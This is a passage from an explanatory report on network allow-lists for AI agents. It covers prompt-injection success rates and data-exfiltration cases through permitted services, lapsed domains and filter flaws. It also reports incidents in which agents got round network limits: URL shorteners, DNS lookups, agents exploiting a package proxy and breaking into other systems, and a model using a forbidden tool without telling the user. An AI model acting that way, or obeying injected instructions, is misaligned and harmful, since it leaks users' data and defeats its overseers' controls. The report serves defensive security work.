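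Cutting off the network entirely stopped every leak, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 and 12 of 24 harmless runs, because the rest needed to upload something. The samples are small, and the runs aren't independent because each task ran twice. Many of the attacks failed even without controls, so a result of zero leaks can't be credited entirely to the controls.

A follow-up compared SafeAgents, a guard that judges content, with OpenShell, a sandbox used to block network access. SafeAgents scans an agent's proposed actions and refers some of them to a language model for judgement. Singh and Srinivasa set OpenShell to deny all network access and most file changes. With neither safeguard, 10 of 12 attack runs leaked data or changed a protected file. With SafeAgents alone, 4 of the 8 scored runs did, and errors by the judging model left another four unscored. With OpenShell alone, none of the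 12 runs did.

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely. The attacks were scripted, so the results don't depend on whether a model could resist an injection. All nine network attacks succeeded without defences. A simple allow-list of tools and hosts stopped one of them. Commey's own design, which checks the exact destination of every request and scans its contents, blocked six and held one for a person to review. The two that succeeded both disguised a secret in traffic to a permitted destination.

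An allow-list stopped one attack in nine in Commey's test and 30 out of 30 in Lan and colleagues' test. Most of the difference comes from the researchers' choice of attacks. Lan and colleagues sent everything to an unlisted domain, while most of Commey's attacks relied on something that a plain host list doesn't check, such as the port, a redirect or the content of a permitted request. Neither result is an estimate of the share of real attacks that an allow-list would stop.

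### When the user gives the instruction

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 retries, which is consistent with a true rate of about 80 to 99 per cent for that prompt. The exercise did not test how often employees would fall for such an email or how Claude would respond to a clumsier prompt.

Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. This is a good argument for putting limits on the environment, but Anthropic's account gives no results for the same prompt with egress controls on. An allow-list would have prevented the leak only if the attacker's address was not on it and the agent had no other way to send the data out.

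The exercise also produced an unplanned example of how an attacker may get many attempts from one planted text. When staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### How often injected instructions succeed

Claude complied with the pasted prompt almost every time, a far higher rate than those published for instructions hidden in outside content. Developers report many of these published rates in system cards, which describe a model's tests. Several come from benchmarks by Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks from public competitions.

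The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, had a success rate of 4.7 per cent, which rose to 63 per cent after 100 attempts. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 are much lower, although the benchmarks may differ. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has newer figures, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers OpenAI's results.

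| Model | Test | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan benchmark | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |
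| Claude Fable 5.1 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection tests | 3.77% | – |

Even when a single attempt rarely succeeds, repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one will. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability c, that chance is 1 − (1 − c)^k over k attempts. Fable 5.1 failed in 5 of 7,124 benchmark runs, or 0.07 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is about 1 per cent, which matches the published figure.

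The rate also depends heavily on the attacker. Fable 5.1's two rows differ by a factor of about 90. The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, while the adaptive attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, since real attackers don't know the target so well and risk detection if they keep trying. With classifiers that check tool results for injected instructions, the rate fell to 2.05 per cent of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. A newer model can also be less resistant. Without the classifiers, Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of only 0.3 per cent on the same test.

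Other developers' models did worse on Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark. The best of them had an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent over 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24 and 53 per cent.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The same article gives Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent over 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In Anthropic's September card, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.8 per cent. A published rate is therefore best read as a result against the attacks known at the time.

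### Estimating the number of leaks

A simple formula combines these rates with the effect of an allow-list:

```text
expected leaks = attempts × chance the agent complies × chance the destination is reachable
```

Suppose the retailer's support agent receives 10,000 injected instructions a year to send out customer data. The table uses Fable 5.1's lowest and highest rates for these. It also includes five prompts that staff paste in after a phishing email, at the 96 per cent rate from Anthropic's exercise. The 5 per cent chance that the allow-list leaves the attacker's destination reachable is invented for illustration.

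| Attempts | Agent complies | Leaks with no allow-list | Leaks if 5% of destinations are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.26% | 926 | 46 |
| 5 pasted prompts | 96% | 4.8 | 0.24 |

If leaks are independent, an expected 0.5 leaks a year still means a roughly 39 per cent chance of at least one. Five pasted prompts produce almost half as many expected leaks as 10,000 hidden instructions at the lower rate, which is a reason not to judge the risk by injection benchmarks alone.

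An attempt can reach its destination if the filter isn't working or if it uses a route the filter permits. If f is the share of attempts made while the filter isn't working, and p is the share of the remaining attempts that use a permitted route, the chance that a destination is reachable is f + (1 − f) × p. If the filter is down for 1 per cent of attempts and p is 5 per cent, the chance is 5.95 per cent. Even if the list permitted nothing useful to an attacker, the 1 per cent of attempts made without a filter would still produce an expected 0.1 leaks a year at the lower compliance rate.

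In the three experiments, this chance was zero in Lan and colleagues' test, 2 in 5 and 4 in 6 in Singh and Srinivasa's two sets, and 8 in 9 for Commey's simple allow-list. These values depend on the attacks the researchers chose and don't show how often real attackers aim for permitted destinations. Attackers would probably do so more often if allow-lists became common, because they would have more reason to look for services that most lists permit.

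The formula also treats compliance and reachability as independent. If they were, making the model ten times more resistant and cutting reachable destinations to a tenth would together reduce leaks a hundredfold. But an attacker skilled enough to write a successful injection is probably also better at choosing a reachable destination, so the combined benefit would be smaller.

Agents also try to get past network limits even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 describes attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions the company monitored internally. In one case, an early version of the model tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a method similar to one an earlier model had used in training. The request failed because this sandbox didn't have the weakness that the earlier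 model had exploited. In another case, a near-final version fetched a web page with a tool it had been instructed not to use for that purpose, and didn't tell the user.

Agents may also keep trying after a refusal. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in restricted environments, blocked network requests were the most common kind of denial. Runs with at least one blocked request averaged 10.5 of them, compared with 1.4 for denials over user privileges. Repeating a request doesn't get it past a fixed rule, but an agent that tries different routes may find one the rules don't cover.

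## How can data still leave when an allow-list is in force?

An allow-list limits where a request may go, but not who receives the data there, and it applies only to requests that pass through the filter. Since 2025, vendors and outside researchers have published cases in which data left, or could have left, through a permitted service, a listed domain that had changed owners, a flaw in the filter, a tool the filter didn't cover, or a route the model found for itself. In several of these cases, the filter worked as designed but failed because of something it didn't check.

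### A permitted service and an attacker's account

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The user chooses a folder to share with it. The allow-list includes api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't work without calling Anthropic's service.

An outside party showed Anthropic that this entry was enough to steal the folder's contents. A malicious file in the folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through the Files API, the part of Anthropic's service that stores customers' files. The egress proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

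The other protections worked but made no difference. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, but the attacker didn't need them, having supplied a key. Keeping the agent away from the rest of the computer didn't help either, because the attacker only wanted the folder.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allow-list entry as a "capability grant" that permits every function an agent can reach at that domain. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Cowork needed api.anthropic.com to send text to a model and receive the reply, but the entry also permitted file uploads to anyone's account. For other entries, an operator can ask what an outsider with an account at the service could receive through it. The retailer's ticket system, for example, might let the agent forward a ticket to any email address or export a whole queue, although the agent only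 needs to write replies.

Anthropic fixed this with the decrypting proxy, which runs inside the virtual machine and accepts only the session's own token. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from the internet, because Cowork's proxies couldn't check a request that starts on those servers. Anthropic put the token check in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, so they can't determine which key the session should be using.

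Pluto Security, which analyzed Cowork's design, found that the agent's background program has administrator rights inside the virtual machine, where the proxy also runs. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work against an agent with that level of control, and the proxy is presumably not one of them. The fix should work well against a misled agent, but less well against one that attacks the proxy.

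### Domains that should not have been on the list

An allow-list entry can become unsafe without anyone editing the list. In September 2025, Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Noma's researchers hid instructions in a public web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent gathered customer records, and its answer triggered a request that sent them to an outside domain. The domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted sites, but its registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

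Salesforce took the domain back and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce's output. The new list still relies on domain names, so data sent to a listed domain goes to whoever currently holds the registration. The retailer would face the same problem if a small manufacturer went out of business and its domain stayed on the list. The best protection is to record who owns each domain and why the agent needs it, and to delete the entry when the agent no longer does.

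Other allow-list entries are unsafe from the start. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor tested Google's coding agent, Antigravity, with a web page that contained hidden instructions. The agent collected the user's credentials and some code, then opened a web address with that data in it. Antigravity's browser allowed the request because its default list of permitted sites included a public service that records any request and shows it to whoever set up the address. Developers use such services to test software, but attackers can use them to collect stolen data, so this one entry made the whole list ineffective.

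The Antigravity test also showed that a check on one tool may achieve little. A setting stopped the agent's file reader from opening the credentials file, so the agent read it with a shell command instead.

An operator can't assess a default entry, or delete an unsafe one, without knowing it exists. In April 2026, Pluto Security tested Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic service that runs agents in the cloud, and permitted a single host. The sandbox's access token listed seven hosts because Anthropic had added six for its own operations, including an outside error-reporting service and a test version of its API. Pluto accepts that the platform needs to reach some of Anthropic's infrastructure, but the configuration that the operator could retrieve didn't show the six added hosts.

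Any program in the sandbox could also read the token, so a hijacked agent could have learned which destinations were open. Pluto suggests using a token that contains no readable information. The service was in public beta at the time, and Anthropic may have changed it since.

### A flaw in the filter

Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, lets customers restrict network access to approved destinations. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR found a way for data to leave without the sandbox connecting directly to an unapproved server. Servers use digital certificates to prove their identity, and a specially made certificate could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server and pass information on.

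Vercel's filter checked the sandbox's connection to an approved server, but not what that server did afterwards. A second destination filter would not have helped, because it would have checked the same approved connection.

AIR published the flaw on 12 October 2026. Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to find a patch, and there was still none on 13 October. The flaw appeared to have existed for a long time. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but couldn't rule that out. Customers can't repair a vendor's filter, but they can shorten the allow-list, which leaves fewer servers that might pass data on, and keep data that the task doesn't need out of the sandbox.

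### Tools that the filter doesn't cover

Web search in Cowork bypasses the network egress controls entirely. Anthropic's documentation states this, but Pluto warns that customers may easily miss it. The searches run on the provider's servers, and the agent's search terms can contain private data. Administrators can turn web search off, and Pluto recommends doing so unless an approved task needs it.

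Cowork's browser integration also runs outside the virtual machine. It uses the person's real Chrome browser, with its cookies and logged-in accounts, so an instruction hidden on a web page could lead the agent to act as that person on other sites. Pluto considers the integration Cowork's riskiest capability. Anthropic blocks some categories of site by default, including banks, but Pluto found that the block list left out healthcare portals, cloud administration pages, password managers and payroll systems. Block lists usually have this weakness because whoever writes one has to think of every dangerous site. For companies that need the integration, Pluto recommends a short list of permitted sites instead.

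Local connectors, which are MCP servers on the user's own computer, run outside Cowork's virtual machine, so its filter doesn't apply to them. Anthropic at first ran them inside the virtual machine, but they were harder to audit there, broke when the machine was updated and couldn't work with other local programs such as databases. Anthropic moved them out and now treats them like any other software that a user installs, leaving administrators to decide which ones to allow. Custom tools in Managed Agents have a similar gap, because they run in the customer's own application.

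The agent's own program can also send data before any protection applies. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading project settings. Pluto describes a related flaw, in which a project's settings could redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server and expose the user's API key.

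The retailer's policy covers three tools behind one proxy. If an engineer later adds a hosted search to help the agent find manuals, the unchanged policy will no longer cover everything the agent can send. Someone therefore has to check where each new tool's requests start.

### When the model works around the limit

In the cases described so far, an outsider gave the agent instructions or would have needed to. Agents have also got around network limits while trying to finish tasks their operators gave them.

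Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended actions on real websites. In one, Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A shortened address redirects to another, so checking only the first address isn't enough. In another, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. It also thinks clearer statements of the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures.

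**The package proxy at OpenAI.** The most serious published case involved a package proxy, which many coding agents need on their allow-list. OpenAI trained and tested models in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them reach Artifactory, a program that downloads packages from outside and stores copies. According to Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, this was their only permitted route out.

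*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the main events from a presentation by OpenAI. On 8 May 2026, an agent whose task required internet access discovered that it could write files to Artifactory. Other agents soon began leaving each other messages there. On 26 May, agents got Artifactory to fetch outside content, which gave them indirect internet access. A month later, they used a previously unknown flaw to run commands on Artifactory.

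On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials, deleted the messages and patched the flaw. Four days later, agents found a new way to exchange messages, and they later exploited another unknown flaw. They then broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Green, the agents had reasoned that the answers to a cybersecurity test might be there.

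The allow-list permitted one internal service, Artifactory, and refused everything else, but it didn't limit what Artifactory could do. Artifactory could store whatever the agents wrote and contact the internet on their behalf, so permitting it gave the agents both functions.

In July, OpenAI fixed the flaw that the agents had used but kept the service they all shared. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists the broader changes that followed: stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions, fewer standing privileges and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable.

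OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it argues in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a released model would behave this way. It is much better evidence of the risks of package proxies, since a human attacker who controlled an agent could have used the same functions.

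Data can leave through DNS lookups if the filter does not block them. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September, when a research model at OpenAI was working in a training sandbox to identify the author of a public blog post from biographical details and other clues. The filter blocked its attempts to reach search engines but did not block DNS lookups, and the model found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through them. After one test question worked, it sent 18 more. Fourteen of these contained clues about the author, so information about a person left the sandbox without an attacker's involvement. The clues came from a public post, but a customer's record could have left by the same route.

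TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the escape to a gap in DNS filtering and reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

OpenAI then cut off internet access instead of filtering it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from November 2026, says that frontier training runs without a live internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, so they aren't directly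 comparable with the two and a half hours.

OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. Disconnecting the sandbox removes the permitted destinations, but its isolation still depends on software that may have flaws.

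In four incidents at Anthropic, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in an outside partner's environment. The models needed no workaround because a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, although their instructions said they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026.

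Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to keep API keys outside the sandbox. By default, the only permitted connection is to the model's own API. Anthropic also tells partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a false statement may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. Partners should also confirm that each task is possible, because agents often look for other ways to finish a task when its target is offline. The first steps in OpenAI's Artifactory case fit that pattern.

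Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks a tool call, ends the task and alerts a person if the model seems to be probing aggressively for a way out or has unexpectedly reached the internet. OpenAI has a related monitor for long sessions, which examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work for the user to review. Both depend on a model's judgement, so they can miss an escape, but they can also catch one by a route nobody predicted.

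Searching old logs is slower and less reliable. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident because it didn't include the set of transcripts containing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is reassuring, but it can't be used to calculate a rate of escape, because the search deliberately included many runs that may never have had an open connection.

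### Is a sandbox enough?

These incidents started a dispute about whether isolation can contain a capable agent. The security writer Bruce Schneier doubts that ordinary virtual machines can. His *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, escaped from a virtual machine. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many exploitable parts, and that even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display adds more.

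Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, regards the OpenAI incident as an ordinary failure of security operations. Every agent could reach a shared component with network access, which Horatau calls bad design. Browser makers have long assumed that someone will eventually break their sandboxes, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau thinks OpenAI did not plan for its sandbox being broken.

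In September, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed other people's arguments on the question. His summary of the incident contains evidence for both sides. The agents chained together several previously unknown flaws, which supports Schneier's concern. But a team at OpenAI noticed an agent posting on the message board in late May and did nothing, and after the July outage OpenAI rebuilt the server without patching an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Better operations could have ended the incident earlier, regardless of the models' capabilities.

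Both positions imply that a single barrier isn't enough, but they differ on whether more barriers of the familiar kind will keep working as models improve. GitLab (2026) thinks that existing controls still work, provided operators write their allow-lists to minimise what an agent can reach. It cites OpenAI's observation that agents remain limited by the privileges they can obtain and the systems they can contact. This seems right for now, but the agents at OpenAI kept gaining privileges and reaching more systems.

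For the retailer, a support agent that discovers new flaws in virtual machines is probably a smaller concern than an allow-list entry that is too broad or a tool that the list doesn't cover. Released models have safeguards that the laboratories had switched off in their tests, and answering a question about a parcel gives a model little reason to attack the system it runs on. A company that runs security-testing agents can't rely on either point.

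### What each remedy would have stopped

Several remedies add a check that a plain list of hosts lacks. The table applies five of them to the three cases in which an outsider's text caused an agent to send data to a permitted destination.

| Remedy | Cowork | ForcedLeak | Antigravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind requests to a credential | Yes | No | No |
| Permit only read-only methods | Yes, but Cowork couldn't work | No | No |
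| Use a separate list for each task | No | Probably | Probably |
| Check whether a link is already public | No | Yes | Yes |
| Track which data may go where | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic chose to **bind requests to credentials** in Cowork. This remedy suits services where many customers share one address and the credential identifies the account a request will use. It doesn't help when a site accepts requests without a login, as in ForcedLeak and Antigravity. The proxy also has to be set up for the way each service identifies its customers.

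Sometimes the service itself can restrict access to the company's own accounts. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, a company's proxy can add a header that names the company's organisation, and Anthropic's services then reject logins from accounts outside that organisation. This stops an employee from switching to a personal account that lacks the company's restrictions.

A valid credential may still permit too much. The CoSAI industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends binding each action to a principal (whoever is acting), an action, a resource and a condition. A rule for the retailer's ticket replies could look like this:

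| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Principal | The support agent, with this session's token |
| Action | Add a reply |
| Resource | The ticket that the agent is working on |
| Condition | Only the customer who opened the ticket receives the reply |

This rule would prevent the agent from forwarding or exporting tickets, even though both functions are on the same permitted host. CoSAI adds that when one agent passes work to another, authority should only narrow. For example, if the support agent asks a subagent to fetch a tracking page, the subagent shouldn't receive the token for the ticket system.

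Restricting an agent to **read-only methods** stops ordinary uploads, but data can still leak through a request's address, as in ForcedLeak and Antigravity. Even if the retailer's rule for tracking pages accepted only 12-digit numbers, one request could carry about 40 bits (log2(10^12)), or roughly five characters of text. If the tool took the number directly from the customer's order instead, the agent could choose only which of that customer's parcels to look up.

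Using a separate allow-list for each task removes destinations that the task doesn't need. No task needed the expired domain in ForcedLeak, and few coding tasks need a public service that records requests. A shorter list could not have prevented the Cowork leak, because Cowork needs Anthropic's API for every task. It would not have been enough at OpenAI either, where the package proxy was already the only permitted route.

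**OpenAI's link check**, described in January 2026 in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, compares whole addresses instead of domains. A separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, builds an index of addresses that are already public. The agent can open these automatically. If an address is not in the index, the agent looks for another source or the user receives a warning before it opens. An address newly built from a customer's record won't be in the index, even if its domain is well known.

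This test is clever because it checks whether the address could contain the user's secret without anyone having to judge the site. It doesn't show that the page is truthful or free of hidden instructions, and an agent's choice among several public addresses can still reveal a little information. For the retailer, the check would work for manuals but not for tracking pages, since each parcel has its own address that no crawler should have found. The warning also works only if people pay attention to it, and the approval figures for Claude Code give some reason to doubt that they will.

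OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting from February 2026, is stricter. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and it turns off some features that OpenAI can't make safe in the same way. OpenAI designed it for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security staff. ChatGPT can still read a stored manual in this mode, but it can't use a stored page to find out where a parcel is today.

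**Data-flow tracking** checks where data came from as well as where it is going. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes the best-known design, CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model extracts facts from untrusted text but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy.

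When the program combines several values, only people who may read all of them may read the result. A simple version of the rule is:

```text
readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ ...
allow send(value, recipient) only if recipient is in readers(value)
```

Suppose only the retailer and Ana may read Ana's row in the customer table, and only the retailer and Ben may read Ben's. Only the retailer may read a reply that uses both rows, so the interpreter blocks it from going to Ana. An egress proxy would let that reply through. The interpreter would also block either row from going to a file-storage account or a recording service, even if its host was on an allow-list.

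On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That is a modest loss for guarantees that don't depend on the model resisting an injection. The guarantees rely on policies, however, which somebody has to write for every tool.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trustworthy, which suits an employee better than a stranger who writes to customer support. The retailer could avoid this problem by writing the program for common enquiries in advance, so that a customer's message supplies only details such as an order number. Some tasks can't have a fixed program because the next step depends on what the agent reads in a document. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a more flexible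 design called FIDES, in which the planning model can work step by step while untrusted text stays in variables it doesn't read directly. If the model does read such text, the system marks what follows as untrusted and applies stricter rules to its tool calls.

Both designs suit an agent with a few well-defined tools better than one with a shell, because a single shell command can combine many files in ways the labels don't record. Neither design controls data after it has left, so neither can stop a permitted recipient from passing it on, as the approved server did in AIR's test.

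## What does an allow-list cost in task success, money and upkeep?

A stricter allow-list is more likely to block something an agent legitimately needs. The agent may then fail its task, or finish it in a longer and more expensive way. Someone also has to choose the permitted destinations, review them and handle requests for new ones. In return, people spend less time approving the agent's actions.

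### Task success and spending

The most detailed measurements come from *Permission Denied*, by researchers at the company Accomplish AI. They built Boundary-Bench, a tool that applies security restrictions to an existing benchmark, and used it on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which include compiling software, training small models and repairing code repositories. They tested 12 models, each paired with a harness, the software that carries out a model's tool calls. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for 9,612 runs in total.

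- With no restrictions, the agent had administrator (root) rights, open network access and permission to change any file.
- Without root, the agent ran as an ordinary user, but its network and file access stayed open.
- Under the strictest policy, the agent also had to send its traffic through a proxy with a 205-domain allow-list, could write only to a few directories, and lost further privileges.

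The researchers adapted the default list from Claude Code's web version and added no domains for particular tasks. Before each run, probes checked that every restriction worked.

The strictest policy lowered task success by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised running costs by 16.0 to 167.3 per cent across all 12 pairs. The table shows five of the pairs, with the figures for no restrictions first and the strictest policy second. The last column is the cost of attempting all 89 tasks divided by the average number solved.

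| Model | Success | Cost of 89 tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 | $0.21 → $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 | $0.61 → $0.89 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 | $0.63 → $1.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 | $1.74 → $2.82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% → 67.8% | $316.44 → $375.30 | $4.50 → $6.22 |

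Grok 4.5's task success fell the least of all 12 pairs, but its cost rose the most. It cost about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol without restrictions and twice as much under the strictest policy. GPT-5.6 Luna's total cost rose the least, but it solved so many fewer tasks that its cost per solved task rose by over 50 per cent. A company that picks a model from unrestricted benchmark scores may therefore pick the wrong one for its restricted systems.

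Grok's extra cost seems to come mainly from the model rather than its harness. When the researchers ran Grok in OpenAI's Codex harness, the cost of the 89 tasks still nearly doubled, from $61.69 to $122.32.

With three runs per task, small differences between pairs mean little. The losses are also slightly overstated, because some of the benchmark's checks covered only the usual location for software and failed agents that had correctly installed it elsewhere. Safety classifiers at OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted 98 runs, but about as many with no restrictions (28) as under the strictest policy (29), so they don't explain the drop. Both companies have since released newer models, which may perform better or worse.

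### The network's share

None of the policies restricted only the network, so the allow-list's effect can't be measured separately. The experiment's other results suggest that the list had a small effect on task success and possibly a larger one on spending.

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six required the agent to write to directories that the policy made read-only. The network limits alone made only one task impossible, because it needed a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the allow-list, and no permitted site had a copy.

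The next table covers the other 82 tasks. The cost column adds up the published costs of all 12 pairs.

| Policy | Average success | Cost of one attempt at each task by every pair |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72.5% | $918 |
| Without root | 66.9% | $986 |
| Strictest | 65.1% | $1,125 |

Removing root rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The other 1.8 points are the combined effect of the network limits, the file limits and the further loss of privileges. Some of that 1.8 may be chance, since four of the 12 pairs did slightly better under the strictest policy than with only root rights removed.

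By contrast, about two-thirds of the extra spending appeared only under the strictest policy. Most of that came from the two most expensive models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, so it's a less reliable guide to what a cheaper agent would cost.

The researchers also ran the benchmark's own reference solutions under the strictest policy. Of the 82 solutions, 50 worked unchanged, and the researchers had to write new ones for the other 32. Network limits contributed to 17 of these failures and were the only obstacle in six. Two of those six solutions tried to download packages that their tasks didn't need.

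Refused connections made up 90.5 per cent of all blocked actions, but the researchers estimate that 62 per cent of them went to a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. Among the 2,051 runs under the strictest policy with complete records, 500 had at least one refused connection. These runs averaged 10.5 refusals, and one had 171. Package installers retry by default, so a single command can produce several refusals without any decision by the model. Refusals over user privileges affected more tasks (60, compared with 55 for the network), but agents rarely retried those actions. An operator who counts blocked requests will therefore tend to overestimate the harm an allow-list does.

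### Why blocked agents spend more

When an allow-list blocks a download, the agent usually looks for another way to get the same result. Researchers studied this by running GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, each 100 times with no restrictions and 100 times under the strictest policy. In the first task, building a compiler, success stayed at 84 per cent but median cost rose 2.9 times. In the second, training an image classifier, success fell from 90 to 29 per cent and median cost rose 3.0 times. The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attributed 97 per cent of the cost increase to workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

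Workarounds for blocked requests are expensive partly because the model processes much of the run again at each step, so the operator pays for a failed attempt more than once.

On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that timed out rose from 12.0 to 16.4 per cent, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8 to 15.5 per cent. The share that stopped early barely changed, going from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent.

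Persistence is sometimes reasonable, because the agent can't tell from one refusal whether another source will work. One task required a statistics package from CRAN, the main software library for R. In 31 of 36 runs, the proxy refused connections to CRAN's main servers, and the agents tried one mirror after another until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu repository. In nearly every run they then calculated the right answers. They still failed the task, because each agent had installed the package where only its own script could find it.

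Agents in Boundary-Bench had no information about the policy and saw only ordinary errors, such as a bare 403 code from the proxy. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, found similar behaviour when they removed internet access from agents that were fixing bugs in real software projects. The agents kept retrying installations and looking for other routes, and they produced much more output than agents with access. The researchers used a language model to identify wasted text, but it classified many of the retries as reasonable, so the measured share of waste fell. A company that monitors its agents for repetition or padding could also miss the expense of these retries.

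Zeng and colleagues suggest that the harness should detect such limits, explain them to the model, and stop the run when further progress is unlikely. Adding an explanation takes almost no work, but the saving still needs to be measured. The message should probably say that the refusal is final but not list the permitted hosts, since a hijacked agent could use that list to choose a route for sending data out.

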